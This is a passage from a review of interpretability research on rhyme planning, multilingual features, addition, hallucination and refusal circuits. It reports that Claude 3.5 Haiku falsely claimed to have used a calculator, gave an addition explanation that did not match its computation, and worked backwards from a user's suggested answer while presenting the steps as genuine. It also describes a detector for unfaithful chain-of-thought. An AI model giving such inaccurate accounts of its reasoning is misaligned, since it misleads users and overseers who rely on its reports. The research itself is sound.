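It takes a large collection of couplets to tell whether a model plans its rhymes or improvises them. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) took second lines that a model had written, deleted the first line and the last word, and had the model fill in the last word again. For example, the model might see only "And stood for years, enduring every" and have to supply "trick". If the model had ignored the rhyme until the last word when it first wrote the line, the rest of the line should not favour the right sound. All 23 open models they tested, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, produced the right sound more often than chance. They estimated chance from how often the other rhyming sounds in their data turned up.

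This test requires only text, so a tester could run it on any closed model that will continue an unfinished line. Passing it is good evidence that the words before the rhyme help to set it up. It can't establish when the model chose the ending, because a model that chose it only on reaching "every trick", two words from the end, would also pass.

Maar and colleagues investigated the timing by steering, which means adding a vector to the model's activations. To turn a rhyme with "sick" into a rhyme with "pain", they averaged the activations for lines with each ending, subtracted one average from the other, multiplied the difference by 1.5 and added it at a single token. This requires white-box access but no transcoder. Steering at the last word of the first line could redirect the rhyme in every model. Lines written under steering passed the fill-in test about as often as ordinary lines, which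 indicates that the words leading up to the new rhyme generally changed to suit it. The researchers conclude that models plan from 1 billion parameters upwards, though smaller models do so more weakly.

Steering at the line break, where Haiku stores its planned words, had a pronounced effect only in Google's Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, examined this difference in models of up to 70 billion parameters from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. They first trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict the coming rhyme. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break predicted it well. They then replaced the activation at the line break with one from a prompt that ended in a different word, such as "fear" instead of "fright". In Gemma 3 27B, this switched the rhyme in 63 per cent of completions at the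 most effective layer. It had little or no effect in every other model, but replacing the activation at the rhyme word itself usually worked in all but the smallest.

Most of these models therefore have information about the rhyme at the line break but do not use it there, and instead go back to the rhyme word in the first line. The sample was only five pairs of prompts, although steering on a larger set gave the same result for the largest model of each family. Ma and Rui measured only the final rhyme, so their results do not settle whether the other models write towards it. The results do show that models can produce similar couplets in different ways, and that finding information inside a model is not enough to show that the model uses it.

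### Planning and model size in Qwen-3

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for planning. The first, forward planning, requires that the model have an internal representation of a word or concept that causes it to produce that word or concept more than one token later. The second, backward planning, requires that the same representation also cause the model to write earlier words that prepare for the planned one. If a model represents "Austin" as soon as it reads "The capital of Texas", and this causes it to write "Austin" two tokens later, it meets only the first condition, because it would have written "is" in between anyway.

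They tested five of Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on sentences where a small word depends on a later one. "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an", but only because "accountant" comes next. Other sentences described some animals leaving a group, so that the model had to choose "is" if one remained and "are" otherwise. A third set, in Spanish, required "el" or "la" before a noun. The commoner forms "a" and "are" were easy for every model, so the rarer forms are the real test:

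| Parameters | Says "an" when needed | Says "is" when needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | Never | Rarely or never |
| 4 billion | Sometimes | Slightly below chance |
| 8 billion | More often than at 4 billion | Always |
| 14 billion | More than 80% of the time | Always |

Results in Spanish also improved with size, but no model supplied "la" in more than 60 per cent of the sentences that needed it.

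Prompts alone can show part of why the small models fail. Hanna and Ameisen gave the models the verb, right or wrong, and let them continue. The small models gave the correct number either way, producing phrases such as "there are 1 dog". They could do the subtraction but did not use the result to choose the verb.

A tester with only prompts could not easily tell whether a model that says "an" already represents "accountant" or has learned that "an" tends to follow phrases about financial records. Hanna and Ameisen traced the answers with per-layer transcoders, which write only to their own layer. They found features for "accountant" already active at "is", before the model had written the article. Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely in sentences the models had completed correctly. This effect mostly disappeared when they held all other features fixed, so the "accountant"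 features work largely through other features, such as ones for saying "a" or "an".

The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models had similar features, even though they often wrote "a" where "an" was needed. Multiplying the activation of these features by five in sentences the models had got wrong made "an" much more likely. Someone who sees only the output cannot distinguish a plan too weak to change the article from the absence of a plan.

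Couplets gave a different result. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60 per cent of the time, or 80 per cent if matching vowels counted as a rhyme. In the larger models, the graphs mostly show little planning at the start of the second line. As that line nears its end, features that detect the approaching line end make the model attend back to the first line and retrieve the rhyming sound. This fits Ma and Rui's finding that Qwen3 models depend on the rhyme word itself.

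Hanna and Ameisen then suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and activated those for another sound. The two largest models switched to the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from lines written with and without this change, then had the model supply that word while they steered it towards the new rhyme. If the model had written the altered lines to lead up to the new rhyme, that rhyme should have been more likely after them, but it was equally likely after both kinds of line.

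Maar and colleagues, whose models included Qwen3, had reached a more positive conclusion. Differences between the tests may explain part of the disagreement. Maar and colleagues deleted the first line, so any hint of the rhyme had to come from the second. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and continued to steer it, so the model could take the new rhyme from there whatever the second line said. Hanna and Ameisen's test could easily miss a slight tendency to write towards the rhyme.

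The two results may also reflect planning over different distances. In a few couplets, Hanna and Ameisen found features for a specific last word, such as a "say night" feature, that became active shortly before the word itself, ahead of "in the night". Planning this short a distance ahead could be enough to pass the fill-in test. Neither study of Qwen models found the pattern seen in Haiku, where a word chosen at the line break shapes the whole line.

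### "The opposite of small" in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and it answered correctly in all three. Haiku might have learned a separate procedure for each language, or it might translate the question into English and the answer back. It might also use one procedure for all three, built on concepts that aren't specific to any language.

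The three graphs have largely the same structure. At the word for "small", early features represent small size. At the end of the prompt, features in the middle layers represent the request for an opposite. Together these lead to features for "large", although one important connection runs through attention patterns and does not appear in the graphs. A separate group of features tracks the language, partly from the opening quotation mark before the answer, and determines whether the model writes "large" in English, French or Chinese.

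The researchers tested the three parts by replacing each one separately:

- **The operation.** They suppressed the features for opposites and activated features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt. Haiku then gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt.
- **The word.** They replaced the size features on "small", "petit" and "小" with temperature features from the English word "hot". Haiku gave the opposite of "hot" in the language of each prompt.
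- **The language.** They replaced the features that detect one language with those for another. Haiku still gave the opposite of "small", but in the new language.

A tester can make all of these changes in the prompt, for example by asking for a synonym in French. Correct answers would show that Haiku can do the task, but all three explanations predict that. Lindsey and colleagues put features from an English prompt into a French or Chinese one, and the rest of the computation could use them. We would not expect this if Haiku used a separate procedure for each language.

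In the synonym swap, the researchers set the synonym features to six times their activation in the English prompt, and the answer began to change only at about four times. That crossover point was similar in all three languages, which supports the idea of a shared operation. But as with the stronger interventions in the Dallas swaps, results from activations this far above normal are weaker evidence about how the features work at normal levels.

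The graphs also overlap only partially. Of the 27 features in the groups that the researchers labelled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 had enough influence to remain in all three graphs after pruning. The same feature can therefore be active in all three languages but matter much more in some than in others.

The shared "large" features often connect more strongly to the English words "large" and "big" than to their equivalents in other languages, and answers in those languages depend more on features for saying a word in that language. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the concepts are multilingual but that English is the default output, an arrangement somewhere between a fully neutral system and one that translates through English.

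To see how far this sharing of features extends beyond opposites, the researchers had paragraphs on many topics translated into French and Chinese. For each pair of languages, they divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. This overlap was greatest in the middle layers. It was also greater in Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different scripts.

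### Multilingual features in other models

The opposites task also gave broadly similar results without a transcoder. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 54 prompts, covering six adjectives in nine languages. They found hundreds of neurons that distinguished the language of the prompt, and tens of others that distinguished the word or the scale it belongs to, such as temperature. They found no single neuron for opposites in general. Llama may spread the operation over several neurons, much as Haiku represented it with a group of features.

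Neither study can tell whether models share concepts because English dominates their training text. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, tested this by training their own models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. The share of English ranged from 20 to 90 per cent, and one further model saw no English at all. They then trained cross-layer transcoders and gave each feature a multilingual score. If *p*_l is the share of the feature's activity that falls on language *l*, the score is

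*H* = −(Σ_l *p*_l log *p*_l) / log 5

A feature active in only one language scores 0, one equally active in two scores 0.43, and one equally active in all five scores 1. In the 12-layer models, the average score was highest in the middle layers, regardless of how much English they were trained on. The model trained without English had the same pattern, so shared features do not require English as a common language.

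The language of the output depended on a small set of late features that are active on a large share of tokens in their language. Replacing one language's features with another's moved the word in the new language up the model's ranking, but making it the top answer usually took further changes.

The models still performed worse in languages other than English, even when the training text was balanced. To find out why, Harrasse and colleagues trained some of the models further on Arabic, Chinese or German and compared the transcoder features before and after. The late layers changed most. In Arabic, the tokenizer often split words into small fragments, which the early layers had to put back together before processing the meaning. The researchers therefore attribute the gap less to missing concepts than to difficulty reading words in the early layers and producing them in the late ones.

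These models are small, with at most 178 million parameters, but features in an existing Llama model with 1 billion parameters followed the same pattern across layers. A tester who can only prompt a model could measure how much worse it does in Arabic and, if the developer publishes the tokenizer, count the fragments it splits Arabic words into. But the tester could not tell from a wrong answer whether the model had misread the question or had reached the right concept and failed to put it into Arabic.

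## Adding two numbers, and the model's own account of the sum

A tester who cannot see inside a model can still ask it how it reached an answer. Addition is a good way to check the reply because the steps in each method of adding are clear. Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=" with 95, and Lindsey and colleagues asked the model to explain how it got the same sum.

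### Parallel routes to 95

People usually learn to add the last digits, carry the one and then add the tens. Haiku's graph for 36 + 59 instead contains parallel routes. One estimates the sum's rough size, with features for numbers near 36 and near 60 leading to a feature for a sum near 92. A route of medium precision also contributes to this estimate. Another route handles only the last digits. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a "6 plus 9" feature, which activates features for a sum ending in 5. Together, the routes give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

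Ameisen and colleagues call units such as "6 plus 9" lookup table features, because each works like one entry in a memorised addition table. To find out what each feature does, they ran 10,000 prompts, one for every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. For each feature, they drew an operand plot, a square grid showing how active the feature is at the equals sign for each pair. A feature for one number appears as a stripe. A feature for sums near 92 appears as a diagonal band, since 40+52 and 50+42 lie on the same diagonal. The "6 plus 9" feature appears as a lattice of dots ten steps apart. The plot describes the feature completely within two-digit addition, whereas labels for most features are based on a sample of texts.

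### Why one step cannot recognise a sum

The graph needs lookup features because a single feature cannot recognise a sum directly from two separate numbers. Before its threshold applies, a feature's input is a contribution *u* from the first number plus a contribution *v* from the second. Suppose that a feature should be active whenever the total is 5, as in 1+4 and 2+3. Whatever the contributions are,

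[*u*(1) + *v*(4)] + [*u*(2) + *v*(3)] = [*u*(1) + *v*(3)] + [*u*(2) + *v*(4)]

If a feature's input is above the threshold for both 1+4 and 2+3, it must also be above the threshold for at least one of 1+3 and 2+4, so the feature would also be active for a sum that does not make 5. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint.

A "6 plus 9" feature satisfies the constraint because swapping the second numbers of 36+59 and 16+29 gives 36+29 and 16+59, which also pair a 6 with a 9. A later feature for sums ending in 5 can receive input from several lookup features, such as those for 6 plus 9 and 7 plus 8.

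### Changing the digits inside the model

To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed each group of features in turn. Suppressing the last-digit features of either number shut down the last-digit route but left the "near 92" features mostly intact. Suppressing the rough-size features did the reverse. When they suppressed the "6 plus 9" feature itself, the probability spread over a range of about five numbers, as expected if only an estimate of the size remained.

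The answers followed the arithmetic less neatly. With the feature for "ends in 6" suppressed, Haiku confidently answered 98. It seems to have kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should give 92, because 6 plus 6 ends in 2, but Haiku answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues advise against reading much into such patterns. The interventions are better evidence that the routes are separate than they are for any particular explanation of how the model handles a missing digit.

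Haiku also uses the "6 plus 9" feature in text that doesn't ask for a sum. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a table of astronomical observations, where the next number was the end minute of a period that had started at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year, 1995. When the researchers replaced "6 plus 9" with a "9 plus 9" feature, Haiku's prediction changed to 1998. Someone who saw only the correct year might reasonably assume that the model had memorised the reference.

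The model can also use the same kind of feature for an intermediate step. For "(4 + 5) * 3", features for 4 plus 5 promote the answer "9", but other features detect that the expression continues, and together they lead to 27.

### How Haiku explained the sum

When asked how it got 95, Haiku said that it had added the ones to get 15, "carried the 1" and then added the tens. The graph contains no such procedure. Lindsey and colleagues also traced the "95" that Haiku gave just before this explanation and found the same features as when the prompt was only the sum, so the different prompt does not explain the mismatch. Because the graph is incomplete, it does not strictly rule out a carrying step, but the routes it contains can produce 95 without one.

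Lindsey and colleagues propose that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. It learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, which describe the school method. Its ability to add came from training that adjusted its weights until its answers were right. Nothing in this process requires the model's explanation to match how it adds.

Correct answers don't help a tester tell the two methods apart, because both give 95. Wrong answers can be more informative. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, describes earlier work on long additions, such as those of ten-digit numbers, in which wrong answers tended to be off by one. A tester can see that pattern in the outputs, but the proposed cause is noise inside the model that pushes a carry signal across the boundary between two digits. Models may therefore do something like carrying in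 long sums, even if Haiku's graph for 36+59 has no sign of it.

### Written reasoning that matches the graph, and reasoning that does not

A chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer, can influence that answer, whereas an explanation given afterwards cannot. Testers without access to internals often rely on the chain of thought. Lindsey and colleagues compared three of Haiku's chains of thought with graphs of the computation that produced them.

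In one example, Haiku had to work out the square root of 0.64. It wrote that the square root of 64 is 8, and the graph shows that it did compute this step internally from the 64.

Another problem required the cosine of 23423, which Haiku cannot work out directly. Haiku gave a value and wrote that it had used a calculator. A tester could reject that claim without access to the model's internals, because Haiku had no calculator. The graph shows no sign of any calculation behind the number, which seems to be a guess. This evidence is limited, since the transcoder may have missed some computation. Lindsey and colleagues mention that Haiku could, for example, favour digits that are common among cosines.

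For the third chain, the user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, and Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives exactly 4. In the graph, the 4 from the user's hint and the 5 from the upcoming multiplication activate features for dividing 4 by 5, and these promote "8" as the next digit. Haiku had worked backwards from the suggested answer but presented the steps as an ordinary calculation. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for the division moved its answer away from 0.8.

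The researchers also changed the hint and watched what Haiku wrote. On the cosine problem, its reasoning consistently ended at whatever answer the user had suggested. On the square-root problem, Haiku always found that the root of 64 is 8 and reached the right answer, though it sometimes second-guessed itself. This experiment needs only prompts, and it shows that the hint determines the answer to the cosine problem. Tracing also shows where the hint enters and how Haiku turns it into a false intermediate value.

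Lindsey and colleagues constructed these examples and had a clear idea of what they would find, which an auditor usually lacks. Their graphs also do not show why Haiku attended to the hint at all.

### Detecting mismatches automatically

Checking chains by hand is slow. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, automated a version of the comparison for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Their detector works in four steps:

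1. In each sentence of the reasoning, it picks a few tokens to trace. It favours those where the model was uncertain and where a different token would have changed what followed.
2. It traces a small circuit graph from these tokens, and a neural network condenses the graph into a vector.
3. It makes a second vector for the sentence by averaging the model's activations over all the sentence's tokens at a middle layer.
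4. It links each set of vectors into a graph of the whole chain, according to the order and similarity of the sentences, and measures the distance between the two graphs. A large distance marks the reasoning as unfaithful.

Shen and colleagues trained the detector on chains that people had labelled faithful or unfaithful. They compared it with several other methods, including a language model that judged the text against a list of criteria. The table gives accuracy and F1, a score that is high only if a method finds most of the unfaithful chains and raises few false alarms.

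| Questions | Circuit detector: accuracy / F1 (%) | Text judge: accuracy / F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LogicQA (logic) | 69.0 / 60.8 | 52.9 / 59.4 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 78.0 / 71.5 | 61.1 / 67.3 |
| AQuA (algebra) | 77.0 / 72.8 | 73.7 / 70.3 |
| HLE-Bio (biology) | 78.0 / 79.7 | 70.2 / 69.2 |

The detector scores higher than the text judge on every set of questions, but only slightly higher on algebra and only 1.4 F1 points higher on logic. (A second table in the paper roughly swaps the detector's results for algebra and biology, so those figures are uncertain.) Part of the advantage may come from the detector's training on labelled chains, which the text judge did not have. Detectors also transferred poorly to or from algebra, in most cases reaching less than half the F1 score of detectors trained on the target set.

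The labels are a deeper problem, because the annotators had no independent record of what the model had computed. They looked for observable signs, such as steps that seem to justify an answer already chosen. The scores therefore measure how well the detector agrees with careful readers, and if a chain fooled the readers, a detector that caught it would be marked wrong. The detector also compares the circuits with the model's activations on the text rather than with the text itself, so it needs white-box access for both halves of the comparison.

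### Numbers on a helix

Other researchers have found a different description of addition by starting from how models represent numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three open models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They found that the activations for a number *a* fit the form

helix(*a*) = *C* · [*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*), …], with *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100

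where *C* is a matrix fitted to the model. Each pair of cosine and sine places the number on a dial that repeats every *T* steps, and the first term places it on a line. On the dial for 10, the number 36 stands at 6. Adding 59 turns it nine steps further, past zero, to 5. The dial for 2 records whether a number is odd or even, and the dial for 100 gives the approximate size. On this account, a model adds by turning all the dials and then reading off the number that fits them.

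Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J uses the helix by running the model on a sum with the wrong first number, then inserting the fitted helix for the right one. This raised the correct answer's score by 7.21 on average at the best layer. Inserting the complete original activation raised it by 8.34, and a standard statistical summary with as many dimensions as the helix raised it by 6.13. The helix therefore captures most of the information needed for addition. The helix did worse than the standard summary on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, so the models probably represent numbers in other ways too.

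In GPT-J, attention heads bring the two helices to the end of the prompt, MLP layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not identify how the middle layers build the sum's helix. They suspect the model uses identities such as cos(*a*+*b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) identified 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, about 0.2 per cent of that layer's neurons, which fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Switching these neurons off reduced accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 per cent, whereas switching off all the other neurons in the layer instead reduced it only to 86 per cent.

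Llama uses the same neurons for questions such as which month comes six months after August. It adds 6 to 8, gets 14, and converts 14 to February. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of the activations from a month question into an ordinary sum, the model answered with the total from the month question, or that total plus 100, more than 60 per cent of the time. The test also worked on many questions that Llama had got wrong, such as which month comes twenty months after October. In 63 per cent of these interventions, the total was right, so the mistake must have come in the conversion to a month, but a tester without access to the model's internals would see only the wrong month.

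### Lookup entries or pieces of a circle

In both accounts, models estimate the rough size of the sum, calculate its last digit separately, and reuse their addition machinery in unexpected places. Ameisen and colleagues describe their features as high- and low-precision versions of the dial method, but add that some, such as one for numbers that start with 95, do not fit that description. The difference between the accounts is that a dial applies one rule to every pair of digits, whereas a lookup table needs an entry for each pair.

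The entries may be an artifact of the transcoders. Lindsey and colleagues write in their multi-laboratory review that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures, because they are trained to preserve information but not its shape. If ten digits are arranged on a circle, for example, a dictionary could describe the circle with a couple of features that are active for nearly every digit, or with ten features that are each active for one. The sparsity penalty favours the ten. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) found in a toy model that covering a circle with many narrow features could slightly lower an autoencoder's training loss. Bhalla, Fel and Rager (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, report that autoencoders in practice mix the two solutions, which makes the shape hard to see in any single feature. Both studies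 concern autoencoders, but transcoders have a similar sparsity penalty.

The parallelogram constraint supports the same conclusion. It applies to any unit that adds its inputs and compares the total with a threshold, as transcoder features do. Each of Llama's neurons instead multiplies two readings of the residual stream, and Feucht and colleagues found that many of them take one number from each reading when they handle months, weekdays and hours. The trigonometric identity requires multiplication, which also frees a neuron from the constraint. A transcoder trained on Llama would still be subject to the constraint, so it might need lookup features for a step that the model performs by multiplying.

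These findings do not show that Haiku's lookup features are an artefact, because the groups studied different models. The interventions on Haiku do not settle the question either, since suppressing "6 plus 9" would disturb the last digit whether the feature is an entry in a table or represents one part of a circle. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports periodic number representations across many language models, so it is plausible that Haiku has them too.

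### From one sum to every sum

Like the graph for the Dallas question, the graph for 36+59 records one run, not a general method. It doesn't show whether Haiku would add 27+48 the same way, and it may not include the features Haiku would use for that sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark found the helix by comparing activations across hundreds of numbers, and the operand plots took 10,000 runs. The review suggests merging the graphs of many prompts, or training a new kind of replacement model that preserves the relations between inputs.

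One can also read the connections between features directly from the transcoder's weights, without any prompt. Ameisen and colleagues call these connections global weights. The simplest kind, the virtual weight *V*(s→t), is the fixed factor that Dunefsky and colleagues calculated between transcoder features, with the decoder vectors of *s* summed over all the layers *s* writes to before *t*'s layer. It leaves out routes through attention heads.

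This worked well for addition. Ameisen and colleagues kept only features active on at least ten of the 10,000 sums, and most of the connections between them made sense. Features for particular numbers feed lookup features, which feed features for sums. The pattern in the graph for 36+59 is therefore fairly general, at least for two-digit numbers.

Without such a restriction, virtual weights are much harder to read. Because the vectors of millions of features overlap in the residual stream, two features that are never active together can have a large weight between them, which makes no difference to anything the model does. Researchers call these interference weights. In the 18-layer model, many of the strongest connections of a feature for naming games led to apparently unrelated features. Ameisen and colleagues got a more sensible list by taking into account how often features are active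 together:

adjusted weight = *V*(s→t) × (average of *a*_s · *a*_t) / (average of *a*_t)

where *a*_s and *a*_t are the two activations. The correction has its own faults. It can promote connections whose virtual weight is tiny, and it deals poorly with features that suppress others.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, measured the problem in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. All the connections between its tokens, positions, features and outputs came to about 331 million virtual weights. Some were plainly harmful. After the token "IN", as in the capitalised word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the largest direct weight promoted "utions", a continuation that never occurs in the training text. Other routes through the model outweighed it, and the model correctly predicted "E".

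The researchers estimated how much each virtual weight affects the model's output and removed the weakest first. Removing 70 per cent raised the prediction loss by only about 0.01, compared with a loss of about 3.3 at the end of training. That still left roughly 100 million weights, and keeping only about as many as the original model had parameters badly damaged its predictions. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6 per cent improved the predictions on average, though many only very slightly.

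So a better way of ranking the weights would probably not make the list short enough to read. Turner and colleagues think researchers need a different set of units, in which far fewer connections matter. Their most direct test, which removes a weight and measures the change in loss, required too much computation to run on every weight, even in this tiny model.

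## Declining to answer and inventing an answer

Without chat formatting, Claude 3.5 Haiku continues "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", although the name is made up. Sentences like this in the training text usually continue with a sport, so training rewards a plausible guess. OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that these invented answers, called hallucinations, persist partly because most evaluations penalise uncertain answers and guessing improves the score.

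When a user asks the same question in a chat, Haiku apologises and says it can't find a record of Batkin. Lindsey and colleagues traced what stops it from guessing.

### Declining by default

When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku apologizes instead of naming one. "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" traces the first token of that apology. Features related to sport make Haiku more likely to name a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features has a stronger effect in favor of the apology. These features are active when an assistant questions a premise or says it lacks information.

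The "can't answer" features receive input from features active on almost any kind of chat prompt, so Haiku seems to decline by default. They also receive input from "unknown name" features, which are active on surnames in general. The researchers chose that label based on the features' role in the graph rather than the texts that activate them.

When the same question is about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for Jordan activate "known answer" and "known entity" features. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and Haiku outputs "Basketball". The outputs alone would not reveal this mechanism, because a model that answered by default and declined only when it detected an unknown name would produce the same two outputs.

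Lindsey and colleagues tested the circuit by changing one group at a time. Each multiple below is relative to that group's highest normal activation on the two prompts.

| Question about | Change | Most likely start of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin | None | Apology, 99.7% |
| Batkin | "Known answer" at +5× | "Chess", 51% |
| Batkin | "Can't answer" at −10× | "Chess", 39% |
| Batkin | "Unknown name" at −20× | "Chess", 88% |
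| Jordan | None | "Basketball", 99.9% |
| Jordan | "Can't answer" at +20× | Apology, 54% |
| Jordan | "Known answer" at −20× | An opening that led to words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified", 91% |
| Jordan | "Unknown name" at +20× | "Basketball", 99% |

Most of the results fit the graph, but the last one doesn't. Strengthening "unknown name" never made Haiku decline the Jordan question, even at strengths that broke the model. The "known answer" features stayed at full strength in that test, so they may have kept "can't answer" switched off. The multiples are also very high, as in some of the Dallas tests.

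### A familiar name without the right facts

Haiku declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, one of the researchers on the project, and none of the "known answer" features were active. With those features set to five times the reference level, Haiku responded that Batson had written several papers but it could not cite one. At fifteen times the reference level, it invented a work called "The Batson Principle".

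When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a much better-known AI researcher, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. Several "known answer" and "known entity" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and suppressing them strongly enough made Haiku decline. Karpathy's name was probably familiar enough to switch off the apology, so Haiku then had to produce a title. Haiku did have some information about his work, since one of the published completions goes on to name a paper that he co-wrote. The circuit seems to respond to a person's familiarity, whether or not the model can answer the particular question.

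Other researchers have found similar errors. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) distinguishes false answers that draw on a real association with the subject from those that don't. In Llama 3 8B, false answers that drew on a real association were mainly about popular subjects, and the model represented those subjects about as strongly as it did when answering correctly. A detector that relied on familiarity would therefore miss many of these errors.

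However, fame alone does not make errors more likely. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested models on questions with two candidate scientists. Every model hallucinated less when the wrong candidate was more famous. With one Claude setting, the rate fell from 34.19 to 17.40 per cent. The paper attributes the errors to links between a person and a particular institution, award or field, which can override the detail that should decide the answer. Karpathy's link to deep learning could have had this effect.

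Researchers can also use prompts to measure how much a familiar name encourages a model to answer. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) gave three commercial models short texts about a named person and asked for details such as the person's occupation. Some texts didn't contain the answer. If a text said only that the person had joined a choir, for example, the right response was that the occupation could not be determined. The same texts appeared with the names of 995 public figures and with invented names. One model, GPT-5.6 Luna, supplied the famous person's occupation 17 percentage points more often than it supplied the same occupation for an invented name. It did this only for figures it recognised, and 98.6 per cent of the unsupported answers were true of the famous person.

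None of the three models relied on its memory when the text contradicted it. But offering a bonus for specific labels raised the rate of unsupported labels by 12.4 points, which fits OpenAI's argument about incentives. The experiment used 121,594 different prompts per model, so it shows how common the behaviour is and what increases it, which a few traced examples cannot do. It does not show whether the model failed to detect that the evidence was missing or detected this and answered anyway.

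### Recognising a name and acting on it

Before Anthropic's study, *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) had reported sparse autoencoder features for known and unknown entities in Gemma 2 2B. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the chat model decline almost every question, and strengthening the "known" feature could make it invent an answer. Anthropic's study supported this account with its graphs and added that declining is the default.

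Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, repeated the steering on Gemma and then tested activations that occur on ordinary text. Steering with the "unknown" feature at the published strength raised the share of questions Gemma declined from 33 to 79 per cent. Setting the feature near the top of its natural range, only at the name, changed the share by 1.5 points, indistinguishable from no change. Setting it there to the much higher value reached by steering added 12 points.

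Che and Li also paired questions about known and unknown entities. They copied the feature's value from the unknown-entity question into the other and calculated

share transferred = (rise in declining after the copy) / (natural difference in declining between the two kinds of question)

Gemma naturally declined 27.7 percentage points more often for unknown entities than for known ones. Copying the "unknown" feature transferred 12% of this difference, or about 3 points, and copying the "known" feature transferred 5%. Neither effect was distinguishable from zero. The method can detect effects, since setting a separate refusal direction to a natural value raised refusals by 29 points.

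So these two features can control whether Gemma declines, but there is little evidence that either accounts for much of its normal behaviour. Familiarity may still matter, because when Che and Li instead removed the overall difference between known and unknown entities along one direction in the residual stream, 61 per cent of the natural difference in declining disappeared. They didn't directly test Haiku's groups of transcoder features, but every intervention in the table above was also far outside the normal range.

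A model's activations can also distinguish unknown names from known ones even when the model answers anyway. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) trained a probe that separated real from invented entities in Gemma 2 2B without error. Adding the direction that separated the two groups' activations made the model invent more answers rather than decline more often. They also amplified, by up to 50 times, an autoencoder feature that responds to unrecognised names, but refusals did not change. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues had steered a different feature in the same model, so two features can both look like "unknown name" features and have very different effects. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) reports that measures of the activations distinguished known from unknown entities well at every size of the Polish Bielik models, yet the models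 said "I don't know" only twice in 2,520 answers.

Declining may not be the default in all models either. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before each response began, they took the score of the highest-scoring token for starting an answer and subtracted the score of the highest-scoring token for declining. They then split this margin into contributions from individual attention heads and MLP layers. Components that favoured answering acted early, and those that favoured declining acted later, often too weakly to reverse the outcome. On average, the models leaned towards answering on 27 per cent of the unanswerable questions, with a range from 11 to 41 per cent.

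This is nearly the reverse of the order in Haiku's graph. However, many of the questions here had no settled answer or lacked a necessary document, rather than asking about an unknown person. Developers may also train their models to decline more or less readily. There is much stronger evidence that models represent familiarity than that they all use it through a circuit like Haiku's.

### How specific harms lead to a refusal

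Haiku also declines requests it could fulfil, if they are harmful. It will write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach or with ammonia, but not with both, because mixing them produces a toxic gas. Lindsey and colleagues traced the "I" that begins the refusal. Features for the two chemicals activate features for the danger of mixing them. These activate a general group of "harmful request" features, which activates features for refusing and then for saying "I". The graph also contains features for warning the user, which the refusal features and the features for the assistant role normally suppress. Interventions on parts of this chain changed or removed the immediate refusal, broadly as the graph predicted.

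To see whether the pattern extends beyond one request, the researchers looked at connections that do not depend on a particular prompt, using weights adjusted for how often features are active together. Working backwards from a general "harmful request" feature, they found features for specific subjects, including assassination and blackmail. They also traced 200 varied harmful prompts and found several dozen features that consistently influenced Haiku's refusals. These features fell loosely into several groups, so the refusal mechanism is probably more complicated than a single switch between harmful and harmless.

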